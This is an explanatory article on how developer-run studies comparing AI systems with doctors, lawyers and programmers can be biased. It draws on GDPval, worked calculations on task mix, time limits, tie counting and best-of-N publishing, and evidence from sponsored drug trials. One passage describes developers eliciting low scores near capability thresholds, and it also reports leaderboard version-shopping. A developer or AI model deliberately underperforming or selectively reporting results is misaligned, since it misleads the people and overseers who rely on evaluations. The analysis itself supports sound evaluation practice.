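# Conflicts of interest when AI developers compare their systems with human professionals

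## What a developer-run comparison is and who has a stake in it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often test them against professionals who do the same work, such as doctors, lawyers and programmers. A **developer-run comparison** is a study of AI against human professionals that is designed, paid for or written up by a party that stands to gain from the AI's success. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a large one in 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, had experienced professionals do them, and asked other professionals to choose between the human's work and a model's. A year later Microsoft compared a diagnosis system with general physicians. Universities also compare AI with professionals, sometimes without having a product to sell.

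Few of the people who act on the results can check them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes test scores as stand-ins for abilities that customers cannot assess directly, and notes that investors use the same scores to decide what to fund. Bias in a developer's comparison therefore affects purchases and funding.

### Nine decisions

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* records a workshop keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems, described the standard practice: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Writing and grading the tests are only part of a full comparison, which takes about nine decisions, roughly in this order.

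1. Someone settles the question: whether the AI can replace a professional, assist one, or only turn out a comparable document. The developer's research team normally does this.
2. Next comes the **task pool**, the defined body of real work from which the researchers draw the test tasks. The developer usually sets its limits, and experts whom it has hired write or select the individual tasks.
3. The developer, or a recruiting firm working for it, finds the human participants. Their measured performance on the same tasks is the **human baseline**, the yardstick for the AI.
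4. Each side gets a time limit (or none) and a **resource condition**, meaning the tools, references, colleagues and software it may use. The developer sets these as well. The professionals and the conditions they work under make up the **comparator**, a word from drug trials for whatever the researchers test a product against.
5. The developer's engineers take care of **elicitation**, the effort spent on prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get the best performance from the AI system.
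6. Experts on contract write an **answer key**, the reference answer against which graders mark both sides, or a **rubric**, the written rules by which an answer earns points.
7. The developer picks the graders, who may be people or another AI model. **Blinding** means keeping them from knowing whether a person or an AI produced the work.
8. Staff researchers choose the analysis and the headline measure. A common one is the **win rate**, the share of paired comparisons in which judges prefer the AI's work, with or without ties added.
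9. Management decides what to publish, when, and how much of the underlying data goes with it.

Outside bodies sometimes take over a few of these steps. In safety testing, at least, internal teams typically carry out the assessments and third parties supplement their work, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers.

GDPval is an example of this chain. OpenAI's staff chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, then the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. An OpenAI model classified every occupation's tasks as digital or non-digital, and an occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, after weighting, were digital. Recruited professionals, with 14 years' experience on average, then built the test tasks from their own work. The test excludes tasks that depend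 heavily on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. Patwardhan and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is sensible for a first version, but it also excludes much of what employers pay experienced people for.

The later decisions affected the results more visibly. A general prompt to check files and layouts raised the win rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 5 percentage points. The best model's headline figure, 47.6%, includes deliverables that graders rated as good as the human's as well as those they rated better, so the share of outright wins is lower. Graders saw unlabelled files, but the blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally gave its name.

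*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often get substantially lower scores than the developer reported, and that developers frequently use nonstandard prompting. The developer may have made its system look better than it is, or the outsiders may have put less work into getting the system to perform its best.

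Readers seldom learn much about the people an AI is compared with. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on tests for models that handle both images and text. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, and only one of the 49 mentions a time limit for the people who took the test. Habit probably explains most of these omissions, but readers who don't know whether people had two minutes or two hours cannot tell what level of human performance the AI has beaten.

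### Conflict of interest, error and fraud

A **conflict of interest** is a stake in the result held by someone who makes decisions about the study, whether or not it changes those decisions. Medicine has worked on the idea for longer than AI research has. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for doctors and biomedical researchers in the United States, describes circumstances in which a secondary interest, such as money or professional advancement, may be given too much weight relative to a primary one, such as valid research. Pointing out a conflict is a judgement about the situation, not the researcher's character.

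People with a conflict of interest tend to object that readers should judge the work and ignore who paid for it. The National Academies' committee replied that most readers can't judge the work, that competent readers may do so only after the damage is done, and that many research decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on each side. This reply is somewhat weaker when a developer publishes its tasks, as OpenAI did for 220 of those in GDPval, because a sceptic can then rerun part of the study. But it still applies fully to the decisions OpenAI made before those tasks existed.

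Error differs from a conflict of interest because anyone can make a mistake, with or without a stake in the result. For example, METR (2026), a review by a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, examined a risk report issued in February 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative in its summary of an internal survey. A recount corrects that kind of mistake. Fraud requires someone to knowingly invent or misreport results, but it is sometimes hard to distinguish from aggressive elicitation. Critics accused Meta of manipulation after it entered a specially tuned "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the version it released.

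A study can favour one conclusion without any error or fraud. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents were given the same data and the same question but different personas, in four fields from political science to biology. The agents reached divergent and often opposing conclusions, in line with the beliefs they had been told to hold. Yet 86% of their reports passed an AI review of the methods, and 78% satisfied a majority of independent human experts. This ought to worry readers of developer-run comparisons, because the reviewers could detect so little of the bias from the finished reports. An assigned persona is cruder than a salary or a shareholding, so the size of the effect may not carry over to company researchers. But human analysts have shown a similar pattern. When 42 human teams analysed one immigration dataset, their estimates divided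 along ideological lines, and the agents reproduced 72% of that gap.

Each such choice multiplies the number of possible studies, so even the nine decisions above, with only two defensible options each, allow 512. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists prompt, model, sampling settings, retries, answer parsing and choice of metric, all easy to vary and many without an obvious default. The usual remedy is **pre-registration**, which means publishing a study's design and planned analysis before collecting data. This stops researchers from choosing among the 512 designs after seeing the results, but a company can still pre-register the design that suits it best.

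A single study rarely reveals **sponsor bias**, the tendency of studies to favour whoever pays for them. Researchers measure it by comparing many studies, those with an interested sponsor against those without.

### Who gains from which result

Developers have a stake in their own model beating rival models, and a separate stake in AI in general doing well against people. In GDPval, OpenAI reported that the best performer was Claude Opus 4.1, a model made by its competitor Anthropic. This is decent evidence that the ranking of models was honest. It is weaker evidence that the comparison with humans was honest, since both companies profit if customers believe that AI is close to expert quality.

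Vendors who build products on other companies' models have a narrower stake, limited to how their own product compares with those of named competitors. *IBIB* (2026), a ranking of AI systems that includes no human professionals, is unusually open about its conflict of interest. All its authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, paid for the study, and competes with several of the suppliers in the ranking. They also concede that readers cannot check some of the results, because the test documents behind them are private.

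In September 2026, investors and professionals clashed over an article in the medical journal *JAMA* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. Emanuel and Khosla reviewed hundreds of studies and argued that AI alone will probably do better at the thinking part of medicine than doctors will, whether or not the doctors use AI. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association (AMA), replied that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded trials and that some contradicted the article's conclusion, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). The AMA wants doctors to lead any care that uses these tools. Landymore (2026), in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*, accurately described the dispute as a professional body hitting back. An organisation of doctors has as plain an interest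 in the answer as a venture capitalist does, but that interest doesn't affect whether Whyte's objections about study design are correct.

Firms that sell developers test questions, answer keys and expert labour depend on repeat orders. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that test makers may collude with model makers, or unintentionally build tests that favour particular models. The best-known dispute concerns FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI funded it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the contributing mathematicians did not know this until OpenAI announced a model's score. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that, where regulators rely on such tests, organisations should disclose the credentials and pay of the people who wrote the hardest questions.

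Outside evaluators need access to models, and only the developers can grant it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a few companies. This is true even of evaluators that refuse their money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses significant amounts of free model access from them. In the notes to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, its staff say that the need for good working relationships affected some of their judgement calls. In some cases they left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and few evaluators are this candid, but its admission is the clearest evidence here that access alone can create a conflict of interest.

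Academics can have a stake even without ties to a company. A university group that has spent five years on its own diagnostic program has reason to hope that a commercial chatbot does badly against doctors. The National Academies list recognition and advancement among secondary interests.

Whether a developer benefits from a high or low score also depends on the test. A company that sells a coding assistant gains from a high score against programmers. But Dave and colleagues point out that leading developers have tied their decisions about releasing models to capability thresholds, and near such a threshold a low score may be more useful to them. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained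 rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. When a low score is more useful, a developer can get one by making only a half-hearted effort to elicit the model's abilities. Readers therefore have to consider which result would have benefited the developer before they discount its figure.

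### Three questions under one headline

A comparison can test whether an AI working alone does better than a professional, whether a professional with the AI does better than one without it, or whether the AI does better than a team. Each question needs its own study, but headline writers regularly substitute one for another. For example, Reason's *AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests* (2026) has a headline about AI against doctors and a subheading about AI assisting them.

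A Stanford Law School study is a clear example of comparing AI alone with professionals. Sixteen professors answered 40 questions on contract law, then graded answers without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 pairings (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). The graders belonged to the profession being tested, but blinding gave them little opportunity to favor colleagues out of loyalty. The 75% figure does not measure how well professors do when they consult the model while writing.

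To learn how much an AI helps professionals, researchers have to give it to one group and withhold it from a similar group. GDPval includes no such trial. It estimates the time and money experts could save by calculating scenarios, such as one in which the expert tries the model first and does the job alone if the output is poor. Even if AI alone outperforms a doctor who uses it, as Emanuel and Khosla argue, that doctor may still outperform a colleague who does not use it.

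Developers compare their systems with teams least often, although many professionals work in them. Revell (2026) explains in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's diagnosis system simulates a panel of clinical experts, while the humans in the comparison were general physicians. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the system would perform against an actual panel of specialists.

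Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, the AI alone gets 80, a doctor using the AI gets 76, and a team of specialists gets 85. From the same data, someone could truthfully report that AI beats doctors, that AI helps doctors, that doctors hold the AI back, or that doctors beat AI. Each interested party can quote the claim it prefers.

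## How design choices can reverse a result: a worked calculation

Two research groups can ask the same question about the same AI system, report everything honestly and reach opposite conclusions about whether the AI or the professionals did better. The hypothetical example below considers five design decisions one at a time: which tasks to use, how long to give people, which people to recruit, how to count ties, and which result to publish. All scores are invented except those attributed to a named study.

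### Task mix

Suppose a profession does two kinds of task. Well-specified tasks come with all the necessary information. In the rest something is missing, and whoever does the work has to notice the gap and deal with it. The AI scores 90% on well-specified tasks and 40% on tasks with missing information. Professionals score 75% and 70%. If *s* is the share of well-specified tasks in the test, each side's overall score is a weighted average:

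AI = 90*s* + 40(1 − *s*) = 40 + 50*s*

Professionals = 75*s* + 70(1 − *s*) = 70 + 5*s*

When 80% of the tasks are well specified, the AI scores 40 + 40 = 80 and the professionals score 70 + 4 = 74. When only 40% are well specified, the AI scores 60 and the professionals score 72, although neither side's ability has changed. If *s* is the share of well-specified tasks, the scores are equal when 40 + 50*s* = 70 + 5*s*, which gives 45*s* = 30, so the break-even share is two thirds. Each additional 10 percentage points of well-specified tasks moves the result 4.5 points in the AI's favour.

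Developers have a good reason to prefer well-specified tasks, because graders can mark them more consistently. But some evidence suggests that this preference affects results. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts for GDPval's tasks to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files, and GPT-5 did worse. They also found that models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional up to two hours, and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The prompt experiment measured only the model's drop, and calculating a real break-even share would also require the drop for professionals.

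### Time limit

People usually do better with more time, up to a point. A simple formula with that shape is

human score = 80(1 − e^(−*t*/20))

where *t* is the time limit in minutes and e is about 2.718. The score rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 80%. Suppose the AI scores 60% whatever limit the people have.

With 10 minutes, e^(−0.5) is 0.607, so people score 80 × 0.393, or about 31%, and the AI wins easily. With 60 minutes, e^(−3) is 0.050, so people score 80 × 0.950, or about 76%, and the AI loses by 16 points. The two sides are level at 20 × ln 4, or roughly 28 minutes. Ten minutes might be realistic for a busy clinic and an hour for a difficult case, so a researcher could defend either limit. The resources a study allows, such as reference works for doctors, can have a similar effect.

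The experiments in *HumanVQA* produced this kind of reversal with real people. Participants and 20 AI models answered the same questions about the same images. Thirteen of the models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds. Only six beat people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked, even though the models' answers were the same in both comparisons. No professional works under an 80-millisecond limit, so the size of this change is a poor guide to how much a comparison with doctors or lawyers would shift.

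Fixing the AI's score at 60% is a simplification, because AI agents can use extra time too. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test in which agents write tasks for other AI models, one agent's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when its time limit increased from 45 to 180 minutes. If a longer limit helps both sides, the winner depends on which side gains more.

### Participants

Now suppose that each professional is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right 75% of the time. Against one professional, the AI wins by 5 points. Against three who answer independently and go with the majority, it loses. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. With *p* as the chance that one person is right,

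majority score = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

or 78.4%. This gain depends on the three making different mistakes. If they all learned the same wrong rule and always err together, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Voting also backfires on questions that most people get wrong. When each person is right 40% of the time, the majority of three is right about 35% of the time, so a panel would make the AI look better.

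Research on doctors suggests that pooling independent judgments does improve accuracy. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined diagnoses that doctors and medical students had made independently in online cases. The combined lists from groups of just two were more accurate than individual doctors' diagnoses, and accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine. Groups of nonspecialists also beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, found that pooling radiologists' separate readings of mammograms outperformed the best single radiologist. Both studies combined the answers by formula, so the results may not apply to colleagues who discuss a case and influence one another.

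Researchers who test people individually still have to decide which figure to report. Suppose five professionals score 55, 65, 70, 74 and 86. Their average is 70, so an AI that scores 75 beats the average professional and four of the five individuals, but it loses to the best one by 11 points. Researchers could accurately report that the AI was "better than professionals" or "worse than the best professional".

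In programming contests, the result can depend on both the choice of human participants and the time limit. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) re-ran a long contest with two AI agents and compared them with the records of the original human contestants. The researchers rated the agents' runs up to 72 hours, and within that time the agents improved quickly and then levelled off. The humans kept improving for days, and the top 10 eventually overtook both agents. For the top 50, the paper reports continued improvement but no overtaking. The winner could therefore depend on whether the contest lasts one day or ten, and on whether the agents are compared with the top 10 or the top 50.

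### Counting ties

When judges choose between two pieces of work, they often call a tie. Suppose they prefer the AI's work in 35% of pairs, prefer the professional's in 45%, and call the other 20% ties. A developer can report the AI's win rate in three ways:

- Wins only: 35%
- Wins plus half the ties: 35 + 10 = 45%
- Wins plus all the ties: 35 + 20 = 55%

*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists these methods as the usual options for ranking competitors from paired results, provided that both competitors get the same treatment. A headline can easily leave out that condition. Under the same three rules, the professionals get 45%, 55% and 65%, so they lead by 10 points every time. The AI system's 55% looks like a victory only because readers assume that the professionals got 45%.

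GDPval's headline figure adds all ties to the AI's wins. This is a reasonable way to measure how often the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, but it doesn't show which of them won more often, because the figure passes 50% whenever the AI loses fewer than half the pairs.

A researcher can also drop the ties, which gives the AI 35 wins out of 80, or about 44%. Dropping ties tends to exaggerate the winner's margin. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* gives the example of TRILUMINATE, a heart trial in which more than a third of the paired comparisons were ties. The treatment had 1.48 wins for every loss without the ties, but only 1.28 with half the ties added to each side.

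Establishing even the professionals' 10-point lead requires many judgments. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for the number needed to have a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level, which is 2.63 divided by the square of the preference's distance from 50%. Here that distance is 6.25 percentage points, so the study needs 2.63 / 0.0625², or about 670 judgments without ties. With a fifth of pairs tied, the judges would have to compare about 840 pairs. Lee also found, in comparisons between AI models, that ties are most common when the two sides are close, which is when the rule for counting ties matters most.

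### Publishing the best version

Elicitation usually leaves a developer with several versions of a system, and publishing the best score seems natural. Suppose five versions each have a true score of 58%, and professionals score 60%. On a test of 150 tasks, chance typically moves each version's measured score up or down by about 4 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.58 × 0.42 / 150)).

If the five errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of the five lies 1.16 standard errors above the true score on average:

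expected published score = 58 + 1.16 × 4 ≈ 62.7

So a system that is 2 points worse than the professionals appears nearly 3 points better. The inflation is about 4.7 points with five versions, 2.3 with two and 6.2 with ten.

Usually some versions really are better than others, so part of the winner's advantage is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for separating that part from luck. Suppose the true scores of the five versions have a standard deviation of 3 points. With the 4 points of chance error, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The winner's measured score will be about 1.16 × 5 = 5.8 points above the average version's. True differences account for 9/25 of the variance, so about 2.1 of those points are real and 3.7 are luck. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random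 Walks* (2026) proves in a related model that this kind of inflation is largest when the versions are equally good, so 4.7 points is the worst case for five versions and a 4-point error.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a test on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two models. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was well within the margin of error, but a developer who could withdraw the lower score would have ranked above those four models without improving its own. Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4. The models in the experiment came from Cohere, which competes with Meta on the same leaderboard, so the criticism also comes from an interested party. The test is still good evidence,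 because differences in quality cannot explain why identical copies scored differently.

The remedy is to choose the best version on one set of tasks and score it on another. Hu and Tang, who work at Meta and Microsoft, found that re-scoring on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias from their systems' reported gains. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### How modest tilts add up

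Each change so far has been large enough to reverse the result by itself, but several smaller changes can also reverse it together. Suppose half of a profession's real tasks are well specified, so that, by the formulas above, the AI scores 65 and professionals score 72.5 in a fair test with a 60-minute limit. The developer's researchers then make four small changes. They use slightly more well-specified tasks, because these are easier to grade. They shorten the sessions to fit the participants' schedules. They recruit slightly less experienced people, who score 2 points lower. They publish the best of three versions of the AI.

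| Change | AI | Professionals | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair test | 65.0 | 72.5 | Professionals by 7.5 |
| Well-specified share rises from 50% to 56% | 68.0 | 72.8 | Professionals by 4.8 |
| Time limit falls from 60 to 50 minutes | 68.0 | 70.2 | Professionals by 2.2 |
| Participants score 2 points lower | 68.0 | 68.2 | Professionals by 0.2 |
| Developer publishes the best of three versions | 71.4 | 68.2 | AI by 3.2 |

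No single change shifts the result by more than 3.4 points, and a reviewer who objected to any one of them would seem fussy. A medical association could also enlarge the professionals' lead by choosing more tasks with missing information, allowing two hours and recruiting only senior specialists.

Simple addition assumes that the changes don't affect one another, but they probably do. Less time may hurt people most on tasks with missing information, because finding what is missing takes time. *HumanVQA* measured this kind of interaction. Reading the question first raised people's accuracy by 5.2 points when they could look at the image freely, but by only 1.8 points when they saw it for 80 milliseconds.

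The table also treats the chance errors of the three AI versions as independent, but versions of one system that take the same test will tend to be lucky and unlucky on the same tasks. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), which reduces it from 3.4 points to 2.4. The AI would still lead, by 2.2 points.

### Why a larger sample does not help

Increasing the number of tasks from 150 to 15,000 reduces chance error, making the standard error ten times smaller. But it does not correct bias from the wrong mix of tasks, a time limit that is too short, unrepresentative participants or a misleading way of counting ties.

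The average squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus the square of its standard error. Suppose 40% of real tasks are well specified, so the AI's true score is 60, but 80% of the test tasks are, so the test gives it 80. The bias is 20 points, and its square is 400. The squared standard error adds about 11 with 150 tasks and about 0.1 with 15,000. *Missing data as data* explains how to express such an error as an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen cases that would give an equally accurate estimate. A random sample of *n* real tasks has an average squared error of 60 × 40 / *n*, which equals 400 when *n* is 6, so the 15,000 badly chosen tasks give about as accurate an estimate of the AI's score on the real job as six random ones would.

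*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official figures from 2021. The larger survey typically had 25,000 respondents, and its average error was 37%. The smaller survey had 2,700 respondents but better sampling, and its average error was 14%.

Publishing the best version is a partial exception, because it inflates the score by fewer points on a larger test. Hu and Tang let AI models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever rewrite scored best. The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high when the models chose between rewrites on 16 tasks, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. But picking the best of five versions inflates the score by 1.16 standard errors whatever the test's size, so significance tests remain unreliable. Suppose the AI is exactly as good as the professionals,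 and the developer knows their score precisely. A single test then has a 5% chance of wrongly finding the AI significantly better. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, whether each test has 150 tasks or 15,000.

Repeating the whole study may not expose the problem either. *The random analyst* (2026) simulates analysts who each pick the highest of 2,981 results when the true effect is zero. Two analysts almost never pick the same one, but their inflated figures are close. The effect is similar but milder when a team tests five equally good versions of an AI and publishes the highest-scoring one. The published score varies by about 2.7 points between repeats of the study, compared with 4 for a single version. A second team that did the same would therefore probably get a similar score, which readers could easily mistake for confirmation.

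## What research on sponsored studies has found

The calculations above show how ordinary design choices can bias a comparison, but not how often sponsored studies favor their sponsors. Most of the evidence on that comes from medicine, where companies have paid for trials of their own products for decades and researchers can compare those trials with others.

### Drug and device trials

The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). So if 60 of every 100 other studies reported favourable efficacy results, about 76 of every 100 sponsored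 studies would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

Careless methods don't explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on random allocation, follow-up of patients and selective reporting, and they had satisfactory blinding 1.25 times as often. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. The reviewers inferred a bias that the usual checklists cannot detect. Developer-run AI comparisons could easily have the same kind of bias. Blinded graders and complete data are useful safeguards, but sponsored drug trials have similar ones and still appear biased.

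*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, still cites the 2017 figure of 1.34. Its companion for trial reports, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, asks researchers to state exactly what the funder did, because this helps readers judge the choice of comparator and the risk of selective reporting. UCSF's *Drug company funding drug trials greatly influences outcome* (2007) reported that, among trials that compared one cholesterol-lowering statin with another and declared industry funding, only about a fifth explained the sponsor's role.

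Head-to-head drug trials, which compare two active treatments, are a closer analogy than placebo trials for comparing an AI system with a doctor or a lawyer. Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, took a random half of the trials published in 2011 and found 319 head-to-head trials with at least 100 participants. Companies funded 182 of them. About four in five of these industry-funded trials favoured the experimental treatment, compared with about three in five of the others. After adjustment for sample size and design, the odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high in industry-funded trials.

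The most lopsided result came from noninferiority and equivalence trials, in which a new treatment succeeds if it is not much worse than the old one, or not much different from it. Of the 57 such trials that companies funded, 55 succeeded. This kind of comparison is fair when the new treatment is safer or cheaper, and AI is usually cheaper than a professional. GDPval's headline measure is similar because it counts ties in the AI's favour. But a drug trial must set in advance how much worse the new treatment can be, whereas graders call ties between reports without any such margin, and will probably call more ties when they are hurried.

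Flacco and colleagues also found that more than three quarters of the 319 trials compared products with different owners, but only three were jointly funded by two companies testing their own products against each other. Professionals are in a weaker position than drug companies. A drug company that dislikes a competitor's trial can run its own, but no company owns a profession such as radiology or contract law, and professional associations rarely have a research budget to match a developer's.

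Recent influential trials also tend to favour their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Publishing the full protocol made no clear difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of the trials that did so and 84% of those that didn't. Doctors probably cite trials of successful drugs more than trials of failures, so these percentages are likely to be higher than for trials in general.

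### Do companies simply test likely winners?

Sponsored drugs may win more often because they are better, since a company that has spent years on early research has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug it expects to fail. Flacco and colleagues listed this as one of four possible explanations, along with more rigorous conduct, favourable designs and unpublished failures, and said that nobody could yet tell how much each contributed. AI developers can likewise screen their systems with internal tests before they recruit any professionals.

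If selection were the only problem, each published result could be accurate, and readers would go wrong only by generalising from it. A fair test of an AI system on the one kind of work it does best provides little evidence about how well it does the rest of the profession's work.

Researchers can separate the explanations by finding trials of the same two products with different sponsors. Heres, Davis and colleagues did this for newer antipsychotic drugs in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006). They took 30 abstracts of company-funded trials, masked the drugs' names and doses, and asked two doctors which drug came out ahead. The doctors agreed every time, and in 27 of the 30 they chose the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same pair reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid. Olanzapine can't be both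 better and worse than risperidone for the same patients at the same doses, so the pattern cannot be explained by companies sponsoring trials of good drugs. Both results may still be accurate for the patients and doses in their own trials.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, estimated the effect of sponsorship using 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, in trials sponsored by the manufacturer of the antidepressant paroxetine, 47% of patients responded to paroxetine and 31% to placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to placebo, a difference of 2 points. The estimated effect of sponsorship for that comparison is the gap between these two differences, 14 points.

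Across all the drug pairs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was involved (0.17 standard deviations, compared with an average advantage of 0.35). It was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective drug in its trial. Oostrom found that companies fund better drugs and choose weaker drugs to compare them with, but neither practice contributes to the 49%, because the calculation only compares trials of the same pair.

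Timing could still bias the estimate, because a new drug may win approval after a run of lucky results and then look worse in later trials, when manufacturers sponsor a smaller share of the trials. When Oostrom controlled for the years since approval, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.14 standard deviations but remained statistically significant. Most of the trials concerned antidepressants. The estimate for antipsychotics alone was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so it adds little to what Heres and colleagues found about those drugs.

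The effect was 83% of the average advantage when industry also sponsored the other trials, but 39% when a government or university sponsored them. The lower figure is the better guide for AI, because the usual alternative to a developer's comparison is one by academics with no rival product to sell.

Sponsorship also seems to affect conclusions most when the answer is uncertain. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* compares 89 economic studies of statins. None of the 54 industry-sponsored studies reached a neutral or unfavourable conclusion, while 13 of the other 35 did. Eleven of those 13 concerned people without cardiovascular disease, who benefit less from treatment. For patients who already had the disease, independent researchers mostly agreed with the companies. By analogy, developers and outsiders will probably disagree most about tasks on which AI and professionals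 perform almost equally well.

### Researchers who test their own methods

Few psychotherapies have a manufacturer, but researchers often test treatments they invented or have practised for years. Psychologists call a researcher's confidence in a preferred treatment **allegiance**. In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) looked for allegiance in 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses. They counted a trial's author as having an allegiance if, for example, they had developed the therapy or trained the therapists. The therapy's advantage over the control condition, expressed as an odds ratio, was 1.31 times as large in trials with such an author as in trials without one (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66).

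The figure was 2.39 when the author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. That estimate comes from only six meta-analyses, and its interval is wide (1.15 to 4.99). Still, this arrangement is the most like a developer-run comparison, in which the people who built the AI system also choose its prompts and tools. The effect appeared only when nobody had assessed whether the therapists delivered the treatment as intended (1.54, against 0.99 when someone had). The equivalent in an AI study would be for an outsider to confirm that both sides worked under the published conditions.

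The selection argument also applies here, since researchers may prefer a therapy because it works. In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues set up an analysis in which the link between allegiance and results should have disappeared if real differences in efficacy fully explained it. A substantial link remained, and they concluded that allegiance is a cause of bias.

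The evidence is mixed. In 12 of the 30 meta-analyses that Dragioti and colleagues examined, the difference was in the opposite direction, and they found no clear allegiance effect for cognitive behavioural therapy, the most heavily studied type. *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy*, a later review of 20 trials of that trauma treatment, also found no association between allegiance and results. Perhaps a detailed treatment manual makes it harder for researchers to favour the treatment they prefer.

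*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* found no clear overall effect of allegiance in the trials it examined, which compared humanistic therapy with other kinds. The paper describes allegiance as an ordinary human tendency to believe in one's own ideas, and recommends trials in which each treatment's supporters plan and supervise their own side. In comparisons between AI and professionals, this would mean letting doctors or lawyers set the conditions for the human participants.

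### How results come to favour the sponsor

Oostrom found that sponsors pick weaker rival drugs, and studies that compare an AI with trainees, or with specialists working outside their own field, similarly use a weaker comparator. Kakazu, Assis and colleagues (2025) provide a closer parallel in *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy*, a review of 28 comparisons involving therapy software for insomnia. Half of them set the software against minimal help, such as advice on sleep habits, and about a third against a waiting list or no treatment. Only a handful compared it with a human therapist, and the developers had funded none of those. These comparisons are too few to show that developers avoid testing against therapists, but they show how a product can build up a long record of success without being tested against the professional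 it might replace.

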